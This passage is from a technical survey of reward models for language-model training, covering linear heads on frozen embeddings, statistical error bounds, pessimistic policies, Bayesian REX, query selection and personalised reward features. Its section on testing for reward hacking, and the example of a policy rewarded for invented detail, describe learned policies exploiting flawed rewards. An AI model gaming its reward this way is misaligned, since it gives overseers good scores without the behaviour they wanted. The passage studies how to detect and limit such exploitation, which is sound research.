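Yang and colleagues' results are also mixed. Across their six benchmarks, R1-Reward averaged 66.5%, while two scalar models that score each response separately averaged 63.0% and 61.4%. Their own model, which reads all the candidates together, averaged 71.2%, slightly more than the 69.5% of GPT-5 acting as a judge. In Sharma and colleagues' test on reviewers' questions, GPT-5 without special training averaged 53%, far below their trained heads. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may already be out of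 date.

### How common the linear head still is

Lambert writes in his September 2026 edition that the most common way to implement a reward model is to add a small linear head to a language model. In his overview of reward model types, the standard one applies this head to the last token's hidden state. His code for two related types also uses linear layers. An outcome reward model, which predicts whether a solution will be correct, applies one at every token. A process reward model, which judges each step of a solution, applies one with three outputs (correct, neutral and incorrect) at the end of each step. Yang and colleagues also described the linear head as the conventional design in April 2026, though they do not use it.

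These are experts' descriptions, and neither source includes a count of how many systems use each approach. Lambert also writes largely about open tools, and companies seldom publish the details of the reward models behind their products. Reward models for images and video vary more. Zhang and colleagues report that the developers of Seed 1.5 VL and Keye-VL, which both handle images and text, use generative judges.

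The reward model has also become a smaller part of training. Lambert describes learning from human preferences as one of several training stages. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, developers now often use the result of the check as the reward, without an embedding or weight vector.

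## What can be guaranteed when the embedding is frozen

Freezing the backbone restores the setting of classic inverse reinforcement learning, where the embedding φ is fixed and only the weights w are unknown. If the true reward is a linear function of φ, we can work out how far the fitted w is likely to be from the true w, and how much reward a policy that relies on the fitted w can lose.

### Standard errors for a linear head

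With φ fixed, fitting w to comparisons is logistic regression, and the classical statistics of logistic regression applies. Write z for the first response's embedding minus the second's, so that people prefer the first with probability p = σ(w · z). Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the standard result to reward models. Given enough comparisons, the fitted weights are approximately normally distributed around the true ones, and their covariance matrix is the inverse of the Fisher information

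I = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where the sum runs over the comparisons. A comparison contributes a lot if the two embeddings are far apart, which makes z zᵀ large, and if the outcome is uncertain, which brings p(1 − p) close to its maximum of 0.25. A chess game between a world champion and a beginner, to use their analogy, teaches us little about either player.

Suppose the embedding has two directions, and in every comparison so far the responses differed by one unit along just one of them. In direction 1, the response with more of the feature won 70 of 100 comparisons. The fitted weight is log(70/30) = 0.85, the information is 100 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 21, and the standard error is 1/√21 = 0.22. In direction 2, the response with more of the feature won 3 of 4. The fitted weight is log(3/1) = 1.10, but the information is only 0.75 and the standard error is 1.15.

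A policy must choose between a response with one unit of direction 1 and a response with one unit of direction 2. A greedy policy chooses direction 2 because it has the higher fitted reward, but the evidence for direction 2 is very thin. If people were indifferent to both directions, direction 2 would still win at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time, while direction 1 would win 70 or more of 100 less than once in 20,000 attempts. Subtracting one standard error from each weight leaves 0.63 for direction 1 and slightly less than zero for direction 2, so a cautious policy chooses direction 1.

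(Four comparisons are too few for the normal approximation to be accurate. Had direction 2 won all four, its fitted weight would have been infinite.)

### Coverage

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a result of this kind without the normal approximation. They assume that φ is known and fixed, that the true reward is w* · φ for some w* of length at most B, that the embeddings have bounded length, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. They acknowledge that the developers of InstructGPT could also train the backbone, but set this aside for simplicity.

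Let Σ be the average of z zᵀ over the n comparisons, and let ŵ be the fitted weights. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w*)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (ŵ − w*)) ≤ C · √((k + log(1/δ))/(κ²n) + λB²)

Here k is the length of the embedding, C is an unspecified constant, λ is any positive number, I is now the identity matrix, and κ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take.

The left-hand side measures the distance between ŵ and w*, with the error in each direction weighted by how much the comparisons vary along that direction, which is what coverage means here. In the example above, Σ has diagonal entries 100/104 and 4/104. If we ignore λ, an error of 1 in the first weight alone makes the left-hand side 0.98, while the same error in the second weight alone makes it 0.20. If no two compared responses differed along some direction, the error in that direction could be any size up to the limit B.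 The left-hand side can therefore be very small even when some weights are badly wrong.

The constants make the bound hard to use numerically. If the scores of two responses can differ by at most 2, κ is 0.105. If they can differ by 10, κ is 0.000045, and because κ enters squared, the bound then requires about five million times as many comparisons. This is a worst case, in which every comparison could be as lopsided as the assumptions permit. The bound is mostly useful for showing that the error shrinks as 1/√n, grows with √k, and is controlled only in covered directions.

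The same method gives a bound for the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, where the data are an expert's paths. Zhu and colleagues present it as the first sample-complexity bound for that model. This bound is much weaker than the one for comparisons, because it grows with the number of paths the expert could have taken.

### Greedy and pessimistic policies

Does a small error in the covered directions make for a good policy? Zhu and colleagues show by example that it need not. There are four possible responses:

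| Response | Embedding | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and D is the best response. The data consist of one comparison between B and C and n − 1 comparisons between A and B. Since A and B differ only in the second coordinate, w₂ is well estimated, but the only evidence about w₁ is the comparison between B and C. B is worse than C by one point, but people still choose it with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When they do, the fitted w₁ is positive, A and B appear to be the best responses, and the greedy policy picks one of them, losing at least 1.0 compared with D.

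Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because every additional comparison is between A and B. By the theorem, the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error of ŵ in the covered directions fell as predicted, but the greedy policy did not become good.

The remedy is the cautious choice from the two-direction example, generalised. Take the set of all weight vectors that satisfy the error bound, evaluate each policy under the least favourable of them, and choose the policy whose worst case is best. For a linear reward, the worst case has a simple formula. Let μ be the policy's average embedding minus a fixed reference vector v, and let f be the right-hand side of the error bound. The pessimistic value of the policy is

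ŵ · μ − f · √(μᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ μ)

The first term is the fitted value, computed from feature expectations as in Abbeel and Ng's work. The second is a penalty, which is large when μ points in a direction that the comparisons hardly cover. In the two-direction example, with λ close to zero and v = 0, the penalty is five times as large for direction 2 as for direction 1, since √(100/4) = 5.

The guarantee takes three steps. The loss of the pessimistic policy is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the pessimistic one. Split this into

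1. the best policy's true value minus its pessimistic value,
2. the best policy's pessimistic value minus that of the chosen policy,
3. the chosen policy's pessimistic value minus its true value.

The quantity in step 2 cannot be positive, because the chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value. The quantity in step 3 cannot be positive either, as long as the true w lies in the set, because the worst-case value over the set is never higher than the true value. That leaves the first quantity, which is at most twice the penalty for the best policy. The data therefore don't have to cover every policy, only a good one. In the example with four responses, D differs from C only in the second coordinate, which the data cover very well, so the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks towards zero as n grows. Zhu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can improve on this rate by more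 than a constant factor.

The vector v is included because only differences between responses matter. Suppose that the only two responses have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0). They differ only in the second coordinate, so the comparisons don't cover the first. With v = 0, the penalty for the first coordinate could be very large, even though both responses share that coordinate and it can't affect the choice. Setting v = (1, 0) removes this penalty. The suggested rule of thumb is to set v to the most common embedding in the data.

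Pessimism lies between matching the expert's feature expectations, which is safe under every w of length at most 1, and greedily maximising a single fitted w. It protects against a set of weight vectors that shrinks as data accumulate.

Developers of language models don't usually compute this penalty, but they commonly penalise the policy for moving away from the original language model. Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis gives a reason to do this, since a policy that stays close to the original is more likely to stay in the region the comparisons cover. This is a rough substitute because it discourages every departure from the original model, including those along directions that thousands of comparisons have covered.

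The proof also shows that the guarantee is weaker if the backbone is trainable. When the reward is not linear in its parameters, the error bound has an extra term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as the parameters change, and this term doesn't go away as n increases. For a linear reward, the curvature is zero and the term disappears. The paper left open how to remove it in other cases.

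### What a wide embedding costs

The hidden state of a language model often has several thousand numbers, far more than a designer would list by hand. Put γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 into Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations:

- for k = 10, m ≥ 2,000 · log(400), or about 12,000 demonstrations;
- for k = 4,096, m ≥ 819,200 · log(163,840), or about 9.8 million.

The number rises by a factor of about 820. The leading k multiplies it by 410, and the logarithm doubles that. A reward model that scores each response once has no later steps to discount, so γ = 0 and the largest possible value is 1 instead of 10. If we again allow an error of a tenth of that maximum, both numbers stay the same.

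Even these figures rely on a proof that requires every feature to lie between 0 and 1, but the entries of a hidden state can be negative or much larger than 1, so they need rescaling first. If entry i always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, rescaling replaces hᵢ with (hᵢ − aᵢ)/(bᵢ − aᵢ). The weight wᵢ must then become wᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ) to leave the reward unchanged apart from a constant, and the condition that the absolute weights sum to at most 1 now applies to these new weights. If their absolute values sum to 10 instead, keeping the same accuracy in the original units takes 100 times as many demonstrations. The limits aᵢ and bᵢ must also hold for every response that the expert or the apprentice might produce, and nobody can determine such limits from a sample.

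The picture improves if the embeddings vary mainly along a few directions. The k in the error bound for comparisons is an upper limit on a smaller number that appears in the proof by Zhu and colleagues, the effective dimension

Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)

where sᵢ is the average squared difference between compared responses along direction i (the directions here are the eigenvectors of the matrix Σ). A direction with sᵢ far above λ counts as nearly 1, and one with sᵢ far below λ counts as nearly 0. Suppose that 50 of the 4,096 directions have sᵢ = 1 and the rest have sᵢ = 0.0001. With λ = 0.01, the effective dimension is about 90. The price is the term λB², which for B = 1 adds an error of up to about 0.1 times C however many comparisons there are.

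Keeping only the 50 strong directions has a similar effect for demonstrations, lowering the bound from 9.8 million to about 76,000. Any part of the true reward that depends on the other 4,046 directions then falls outside the span.

When the effective dimension is low, learning the covered part of w takes little data, but the data barely constrain thousands of other weights. Those weights do no harm if the policy's responses vary as little along the corresponding directions as the training responses did. Zhu and colleagues expect meaningful text to occupy a small part of the embedding space, and they see pessimism as a way to penalise responses that leave it.

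### Bayesian REX

Three years earlier, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, had used a frozen embedding to estimate uncertainty about w in Atari games. Their method, Bayesian REX, produces a large sample of weight vectors that each explain the preferences reasonably well, rather than a single weight vector.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had existed since 2007, but it had to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem to check how well each candidate reward explained a demonstration. For an Atari game, this takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor for each candidate. Bayesian REX avoids this computation in four steps.

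1. Pre-train φ. The data are 12 recorded games, none of them very good, with a ranking from worst to best. A network turns each screen into 64 numbers. Its training tasks are to predict which action the player took between two screens, to predict the next screen, to estimate how far apart in time two screens are, to reconstruct the screen, and to reproduce the ranking. The ranking alone provides only 66 pairs, and the researchers worried that an embedding trained on nothing else would miss features that matter for the true reward.
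2. Freeze φ and add up the features along each recorded game. The reward of a whole game is then w · Φ, where Φ is a vector of 64 sums that needs computing only once.
3. Sample w. A random walk through the possible weight vectors visits each in proportion to its posterior probability, which combines a prior with the Bradley–Terry probability of the 66 preferences. Each step needs only a few dot products, and a laptop without a graphics processor draws 100,000 samples in about 5 minutes. Because the scale of w is arbitrary, the researchers fix its length at 1 when they compare policies.
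4. Bound the value of a policy. Run the policy to estimate its feature expectations μ, and multiply μ by every sampled w. The result is 100,000 possible values for the policy, and the 5th percentile serves as a lower bound with 95% confidence.

Step 4 relies on the identity value = w · μ. Without it, one would have to evaluate the policy again for every sampled reward.

Brown and colleagues then trained game-playing programs on the learned rewards, without showing them the score. The table gives the average true scores for two versions, one trained on the mean of the sampled rewards and one on the most probable reward. T-REX is an earlier method that fits one reward network to the same ranked games.

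| Game | Best recorded game | Mean reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both versions outscored the best recording in every game. GAIL, a method that imitates the player's behaviour, never did, even though it received ten recordings comparable to the best one. Matching an expert helps little if the expert plays badly, whereas a ranking also contains information about what better play looks like. Both versions use the same φ and the same preferences, but in Enduro one scores more than three times as much as the other because of the choice of w.

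### A test for reward hacking

The researchers also tried to detect policies that earn a high predicted reward without playing well. They had noticed that long games tended to be good games, so a learned reward might give a small reward for every step survived. They therefore took a policy that never does anything, which in Beam Rider lasts until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps, and compared it with policies they had trained on the true score for different lengths of time.

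| Game | Policy | Mean predicted value | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Least trained | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider | Most trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Least trained | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | Most trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

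The test works very well in Beam Rider. Doing nothing has the highest mean predicted value of the policies but by far the lowest 5th percentile. It earns only about 0.001 per step on average, but over 100,000 steps its feature sums grow so large that small differences in w produce very large differences in value.

The Breakout results are less convincing than Brown and colleagues make them sound. They describe the idle policy as high-risk, but its lower bound of 1.0 is above that of the least trained policy, which scores some points. The policy with by far the worst lower bound actually scored 401. The best recorded game scored only 32, and the data did not rule out that hitting the higher rows of bricks was bad. The lower bound measures distance from the data, and a policy can be far from the data because it exploits the learned reward or because it plays much better than any recorded game.

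The researchers then added one game by each of the two suspicious policies, ranked the good one above all the recordings and the idle one below them, and sampled again. The lower bound of the good policy rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and that of the idle policy fell from 1.0 to −13.5. Uncertainty about w seems more useful for choosing which behaviour a person should check than for rejecting behaviour automatically.

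### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

People's judgements are expensive, so it makes sense to use the Fisher information to find the comparisons that would reduce uncertainty the most. One classical approach, D-optimality, is to choose the comparisons that maximize the determinant of the information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weight vectors.

In the two-direction example, the determinant is 21 · 0.75 = 15.75. One more comparison in direction 1 would raise it by 1%, and one more in direction 2 would raise it by 25%. Estimating direction 2 as precisely as direction 1 would take about 108 more comparisons in direction 2, if direction 2 kept winning three quarters of them.

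Shen and colleagues tested D-optimality against several alternatives on language-model data. One alternative, choosing the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, favours p close to 0.5. This can select pairs of nearly identical responses, and comparing those reveals almost nothing. Another is to choose the pairs with the greatest difference in predicted reward. This favours large z, but the outcome is then nearly certain in advance, so observing it also reveals little. D-optimality accounts for both the uncertainty of the outcome and the size of z, because the information contains their product.

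Their reward model takes stored embeddings of a prompt with its response and passes them through a small network with three hidden layers. The output of the last hidden layer is φ, and the uncertainty calculation covers only the linear head on top of it. In every round, the procedure draws 500 prompts, forms up to about 20,000 candidate pairs, selects 125 to 1,000 of them, obtains labels and retrains the small network. They ran it with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets.

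Both D-optimal variants (one of which takes earlier comparisons into account) learned more per label than the six other methods, and their results varied less between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better than large ones. Comparing responses to different prompts also helped every method in most cases, which makes sense because comparisons within a single prompt don't determine that prompt's zero point.

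There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers used existing reward models as annotators and treated their judgments as the truth, so the experiment measures how quickly one reward model can learn to imitate another. Second, φ is not really frozen, because each round of retraining changes the hidden layers. The procedure therefore chooses the comparisons that would be most informative for features that are about to change. Shen and colleagues conjecture that the method works anyway because the reward is already close to linear in the stored embeddings.

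*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, presents this line of work, including a second 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, as the theoretically grounded way to choose queries for linear Bradley–Terry models over embeddings. That is a fair description of the theory. The experiments also support the method well enough, but they use a model that satisfies the theory's assumptions only approximately.

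### What freezing costs in accuracy

Guarantees for w are of little use if the frozen features are bad. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared reward models built on stored embeddings with reward models whose backbone they fine-tuned. Each embedding had 2,048 entries and came from Gemma 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained either a neural network with fewer than 0.6 million parameters or an ensemble of decision trees on these embeddings, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma 2B for comparison. They varied the number of labelled pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to about 45%.

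The savings are very large. Training on 10,000 samples and evaluating on 4,000 took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor for the small network, and 79 minutes on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Gemma. The cost in accuracy depended on the task:

- On the Harmless data, the frozen embeddings matched the fine-tuned models.
- On the Helpful data, they fell behind the fine-tuned Gemma, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels.
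- With few or very noisy labels, they did as well as the fine-tuned models or better.
- They beat the fine-tuned GPT-2 throughout.

We would expect this pattern if the pretrained embedding contains much, but not all, of what people care about. A trainable backbone mostly uses its extra freedom to fit noise when there is little data, but can learn missing features when there is a lot of good data. Sun and colleagues point out that current embeddings come from models trained to generate text, and that better general-purpose embeddings for rewards might close the gap.

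None of their heads was linear, though. The small network can build new features from the frozen ones, which a single weight vector cannot do. So when clean labels are plentiful, freezing the embedding probably hurts a strictly linear head more than these results suggest.

Some evidence suggests that a linear head is enough to judge whether an answer is correct. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same problem and a reward model picks the one to keep. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) computes the reward from the hidden states that the language model already produces as it writes, so no second large network has to read the answers. Neither the language model nor the reward model sees the reference solution. The paper concludes that the hidden states represent the correctness of the reasoning linearly. Correctness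 is a single property with a definite answer, so the same may not hold for helpfulness. The method also reads every layer at every token. A language model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers therefore gives 131,072 features per token, which brings back the problem of width.

Fine-tuning can also make features worse. Kumar and colleagues analysed this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), using a simplified network whose features are a linear function of the input. They assumed that the pretrained features are good and that the test data differ greatly from the training data. On data like the training data, fine-tuning then gives a smaller error than fitting only the head, but on the unfamiliar data it gives a larger one. This happens because, while the head is still wrong, its gradients change the features of inputs like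 those in the training set without making the matching change for other inputs. A randomly initialised reward head causes the same problem, since it at first pushes the backbone in a random direction. Their remedy is to fit the head on frozen features before fine-tuning everything, so that the head is already reasonably accurate when the backbone starts to change.

This matters for reward models because the policy will produce responses unlike those in the comparisons. But the theorem depends on good pretrained features, and the results on the Helpful data suggest they are not always good enough.

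### Errors that no interval for w can reveal

Every interval, penalty and sample in this section describes uncertainty about w, assuming that the true reward is w · φ for some w. If the embedding φ lacks something that people care about, the estimated uncertainty doesn't increase.

In direction 1, the response with more of the feature won 70 of 100 comparisons. Suppose the feature is the amount of detail in an answer, and people like accurate detail but are indifferent to invented detail. The more detailed answer wins 90% of the time when the detail is accurate, a weight of 2.20, and 50% of the time when it is invented, a weight of 0. If the embedding doesn't distinguish the two cases and they are equally common in the data, the overall rate is 70% and the fitted weight is 0.85. After 10,000 comparisons the standard error is 0.02, so the interval is narrow even though the fitted weight is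 wrong in both cases. A pessimistic policy would treat direction 1 as safe, and D-optimal selection would request labels for other directions. A policy that learned to write mostly invented detail would still be rewarded for it at a weight of 0.85, when the correct weight is 0.

Checking whether several heads agree doesn't solve this if they all use the same embedding. Sun and colleagues averaged ten such heads and found that this improved results, especially with noisy labels. But if two responses have identical embeddings, each head will score them equally, so the heads' agreement is no evidence that the responses are equally good. Noticing the problem would require a different embedding or a person who reads the responses.

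## Shared reward features with a weight vector for each person

A reward model with a single weight vector treats every comparison as evidence about the same preferences, no matter who made it. If people want different things, the fitted w describes an average person who may not exist. One remedy is to keep one feature map φ for everybody and give each person h their own weights:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

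Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment already used the same fifteen features for the nice driver and the nasty one, with different weights for each. For language models, a network has to learn the features before weights can be fitted to each person.

### What a pooled head loses

Suppose there are two features, formality and humour, and two equally large groups of people with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Two responses differ by z = (1, −1), so the first is more formal and less funny. People in the first group have w · z = 2 and choose the formal response with probability σ(2) = 0.88. In the second group, w · z = −2 and the probability is 0.12. Across both groups, people choose the formal response exactly 50% of the time. The same happens for every other pair, because σ(a) and σ(−a) average to one half. A pooled head therefore learns w ≈ 0 and predicts at chance. Individual weights predict the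 choice on this pair correctly with probability 0.88, which is the best possible because each person chooses the response with the lower reward 12% of the time.

More comparisons don't help, just as they didn't when the embedding could not separate accurate detail from invented detail. If the groups make up 60% and 40% of the population, the pooled estimate of w · z is about 0.3. The pooled head then always picks the formal response, which people in the smaller group would choose only 12% of the time.

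Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a game to make the general argument for personalization. A player picks one of two responses and scores the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it. In the example with equal groups, a player who picks before learning who the person is can score at most 0.5, while one who picks afterwards scores 0.88. Knowing the person never lowers the best possible score, and raises it whenever people disagree about which response is better.

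### Learning the features, then freezing them

Barreto and colleagues call their design a reward-feature model. It works in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons as usual, but record which rater made each one. An anonymous number is enough.
2. Replace the final layer of a language model with d outputs, which form φ(x, y), and create a weight vector for each rater. Train the backbone, the new outputs and all the weight vectors together with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, using each rater's own weights for that rater's comparisons.
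3. Freeze φ.
4. Ask a new user to compare a few pairs of responses, and fit that user's w with φ fixed.

Nobody has to explain their criteria. If d is too small, φ cannot represent what the raters disagree about. If d is too large, each rater can have private features, and the result is in effect a separate reward model for every rater, none of which is useful for a new user.

Step 2 has the same difficulties as any jointly trained reward model, but step 4 is logistic regression on a frozen embedding, so the classical results apply to it. Step 4 also fits perhaps 32 weights for a new user instead of several thousand. Because the reward is linear, methods based on successor features, an earlier idea of Barreto's, can quickly produce a policy for a new w.

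### More raters or more comparisons

How should a developer spend a fixed budget of comparisons? Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons that each one makes. Take any fixed rule for predicting people's choices, and let L_S be its average loss on the training data and L_D its average loss over the whole population, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

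|L_D − L_S| ≤ 1/(3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is the variance of the loss over one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V_between is the variance across raters of each rater's average loss. The raters are independent, but the comparisons are not, since each rater contributes several. The proof therefore treats each rater's average loss as a single observation, with variance V_within/n + V_between, and applies Bernstein's inequality to the m observations.

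As n grows, V_within/n disappears but V_between stays, so a fixed set of raters leaves an error that no number of comparisons can remove. As m grows, the whole bound shrinks to zero at the rate 1/√m, even if each rater makes only one comparison. For example, let V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

- 60 raters with 100 comparisons each give a bound of 0.062.
- The same 60 raters with unlimited comparisons give 0.061.
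- 6,000 raters with one comparison each give 0.008, for the same budget as the 60 raters with 100 each.

For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one comparison per rater. That would not work for a reward-feature model, because one comparison gives almost no information about a rater's 32 weights, and without those weights the model can't learn what the raters have in common. It is more practical to recruit many raters and ask each for a moderate number of comparisons.

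The bound above holds for a rule chosen in advance. For the rule that best fits the training data, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2M/δ), where M measures how many different rules the model can express. The only general limit that Barreto and colleagues give for ln M grows with the number of users times the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses. For language, this is too large for the bound to be numerically useful. They also show that if all users agree, individual weights don't help and generally increase the data needed.

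### Tests with simulated users

The main experiments use UltraFeedback, with 60,829 pairs of responses for training and 985 for testing, and a Gemma language model with 2 billion parameters. Barreto and colleagues wrote 13 formulas that measure properties of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and the share of its words that also appear in the prompt. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each property, which gives 8,192 possible users, and always prefers the response with the higher total. The reward-feature model is never given the formulas. In the standard setting, it learns from 60 raters, each of whom likes any given property with probability 0.7, and then adapts to 500 new users drawn in the same way.

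With 32 learned features, the accuracy for new users was as follows:

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model, trained on the pooled comparisons without adapting to individuals, scored 62.6%. Ten comparisons are enough to beat it, but a new user with five or fewer would be better off with the pooled model. Starting from the raters' average weights and adjusting them only as evidence arrives would presumably help.

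Another baseline froze the pooled reward model's embedding and fitted a new linear head for each user. With ten comparisons it scored 62.9%, about the same as without adaptation. Barreto and colleagues take this as a sign that features learned without regard to who made each comparison do not capture the differences between people. That would fit the formality and humour example, where pooled comparisons do not train the backbone to represent either. But some of the gap between this baseline and the reward-feature model may arise because the baseline had to fit 1,024 weights from ten comparisons, while the reward-feature model had to fit 32.

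The learned features also helped to choose responses. Two larger Gemma models wrote 40 responses to each test prompt, and the reward-feature model and the pooled model each selected one. Users preferred the reward-feature model's choice more often, and the model's lead grew with the number of responses to choose from.

Barreto and colleagues built the users in all of these tests so that their true reward is a weighted sum of 13 properties. For a less artificial test, they used existing reward models as the users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on another dataset, PersonalLLM. They first removed every pair on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test contains much more disagreement than the original data. They then trained on all but one of the reward models and adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat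 both baselines in most cases. They expect a larger advantage with real people, since each reward model averages over many raters, but none of their experiments involved real people.

### Examples in the prompt instead of weights

A developer can also adapt a language model to a user without learning a weight vector, by putting the user's earlier choices in the prompt. Barreto and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, giving each model ten comparisons per user. Both predicted the simulated users' choices with about chance accuracy, while the reward-feature model was 70.5% accurate.

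Barreto and colleagues suspected that the language models were ignoring the examples and using their own judgement, which has little to do with adverbs or word length. They tested this with a user who cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. The examples made no visible difference. Gemini predicted this user's choices 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o reached 63.9% with ten.

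The prompt may partly explain the poor result. Its instructions were to act as an impartial judge and be as objective as possible, and it presented the earlier ratings as help in understanding the task, without mentioning that they came from one person whose tastes the model should predict. Both language models also date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what current models could do with a better prompt.

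Other comparisons were closer. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a trained network to turn a user's choices into a vector, which the reward model takes as input. On four simulated raters who had all appeared in training, VPL scored 61.5% and the reward-feature model scored 61.6%.

### Reward factorisation

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, proposed the same form of reward at about the same time, under the name PReF. They start from a table that records which response each user preferred in each pair, with a row for each user and a column for each pair. If every user's reward is a weighted sum of J features, the table of log-odds behind these choices is the product of a users-by-J matrix of weights and a J-by-pairs matrix of feature differences.

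Fitting both matrices together is unstable because the loss has many local minima. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start from a singular value decomposition of the observed table, which finds its J strongest patterns, and then train as usual. They also penalise large user weights. Some convention like this is needed because multiplying the features by any invertible matrix, and the weights by its inverse, leaves every reward unchanged.

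The main tests again use simulated users. In one dataset, language models simulated 84 users, each with two of fourteen traits, such as preferring short answers or long ones. After 5, 10 and 20 comparisons from a new user, responses chosen with PReF beat unpersonalised ones 77%, 83% and 85% of the time, according to a language-model judge. VPL reached 78%, 80% and 80%, so the linear form had an advantage only after 10 and 20 comparisons. PReF also chooses its questions to reduce uncertainty about w, and 15 chosen questions worked better than 40 random ones.

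On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people around the world, accuracy improved little beyond six features when each new user answered 40 questions. This number may reflect how language models imitate people rather than how many dimensions human preferences have. PReF requires different people to judge the same responses, which they did not do in the original PRISM data, so language models playing the participants supplied additional judgements. The limit of 40 answers also favours a small number of features, because each additional feature adds another weight to estimate.

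Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of responses to fit their weights, then 15 more pairs that each contained a GPT-4o response and a personalised version of it. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The features were trained only on the 84 simulated users, so a weighted sum of features learned without real people captured at least part of what these volunteers wanted. However, the volunteers never saw responses personalised for somebody else, so some of the 67% might come from changes that most people would have liked.

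### Low-rank rewards and principal components

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes the same idea from recommender systems, which predict a person's ratings from a few patterns shared by many people. It learns B basic reward functions and gives each person a mixture of them. In the simplest version, the basic rewards are A · h, where h is a frozen embedding and A is a learned matrix with B rows. A person with mixture weights w has the reward w · (A h). This is still a linear head on h, so sharing A adds nothing to what such heads can express. The advantage is again that a new person has few weights to fit. The other versions replace A with a small network or also adjust the backbone, so they can create new features.

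The mixture weights in LoRe cannot be negative and must add up to 1. With formality and humour as the two basic rewards, neither group in the example would fit, since each has a negative weight. To fit both, the basic rewards would have to be "formality minus humour" and its opposite. Even then, a person with weights (2, −2), who has the same tastes as the first group but chooses more consistently, would not fit. Barreto and colleagues describe the restriction as slight but potentially relevant. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicts unseen users' preferences better than earlier methods on several datasets.

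*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) derives the heads from an embedding without learning new features. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the embedding differences between preferred and rejected responses vary most, and each direction becomes a head. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, the first head matches the majority's preference and later heads specialise in other qualities. A new user needs only weights for the existing heads, with no further training.

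This method does not assume that preferences have few dimensions. It produces as many heads as the embedding has entries, 2,048 or 4,096, and the researchers did not examine them individually or establish whether the last ones capture anything but noise. The analysis works on a sum of terms z zᵀ, and z zᵀ is the same whichever of the two responses a person preferred. People's choices can therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, and only if it is subtracted first. The heads mostly show how the compared responses differ, and people may not disagree along the same lines.

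### A guarantee for new users

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on how much reward a new user can lose. A learned function turns a pre-trained embedding of length d into k shared features, and each person has k weights on those features. The main assumptions are that every person's true reward has exactly this form and that the raters' weights are spread evenly over all k directions. The shared features must also be unique up to a rotation.

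As in the work of Zhu and colleagues, the policy is pessimistic. If N raters and the new user make n comparisons each, the square of the new user's loss is at most of the order of

k · log(M)/(N n) + k/n

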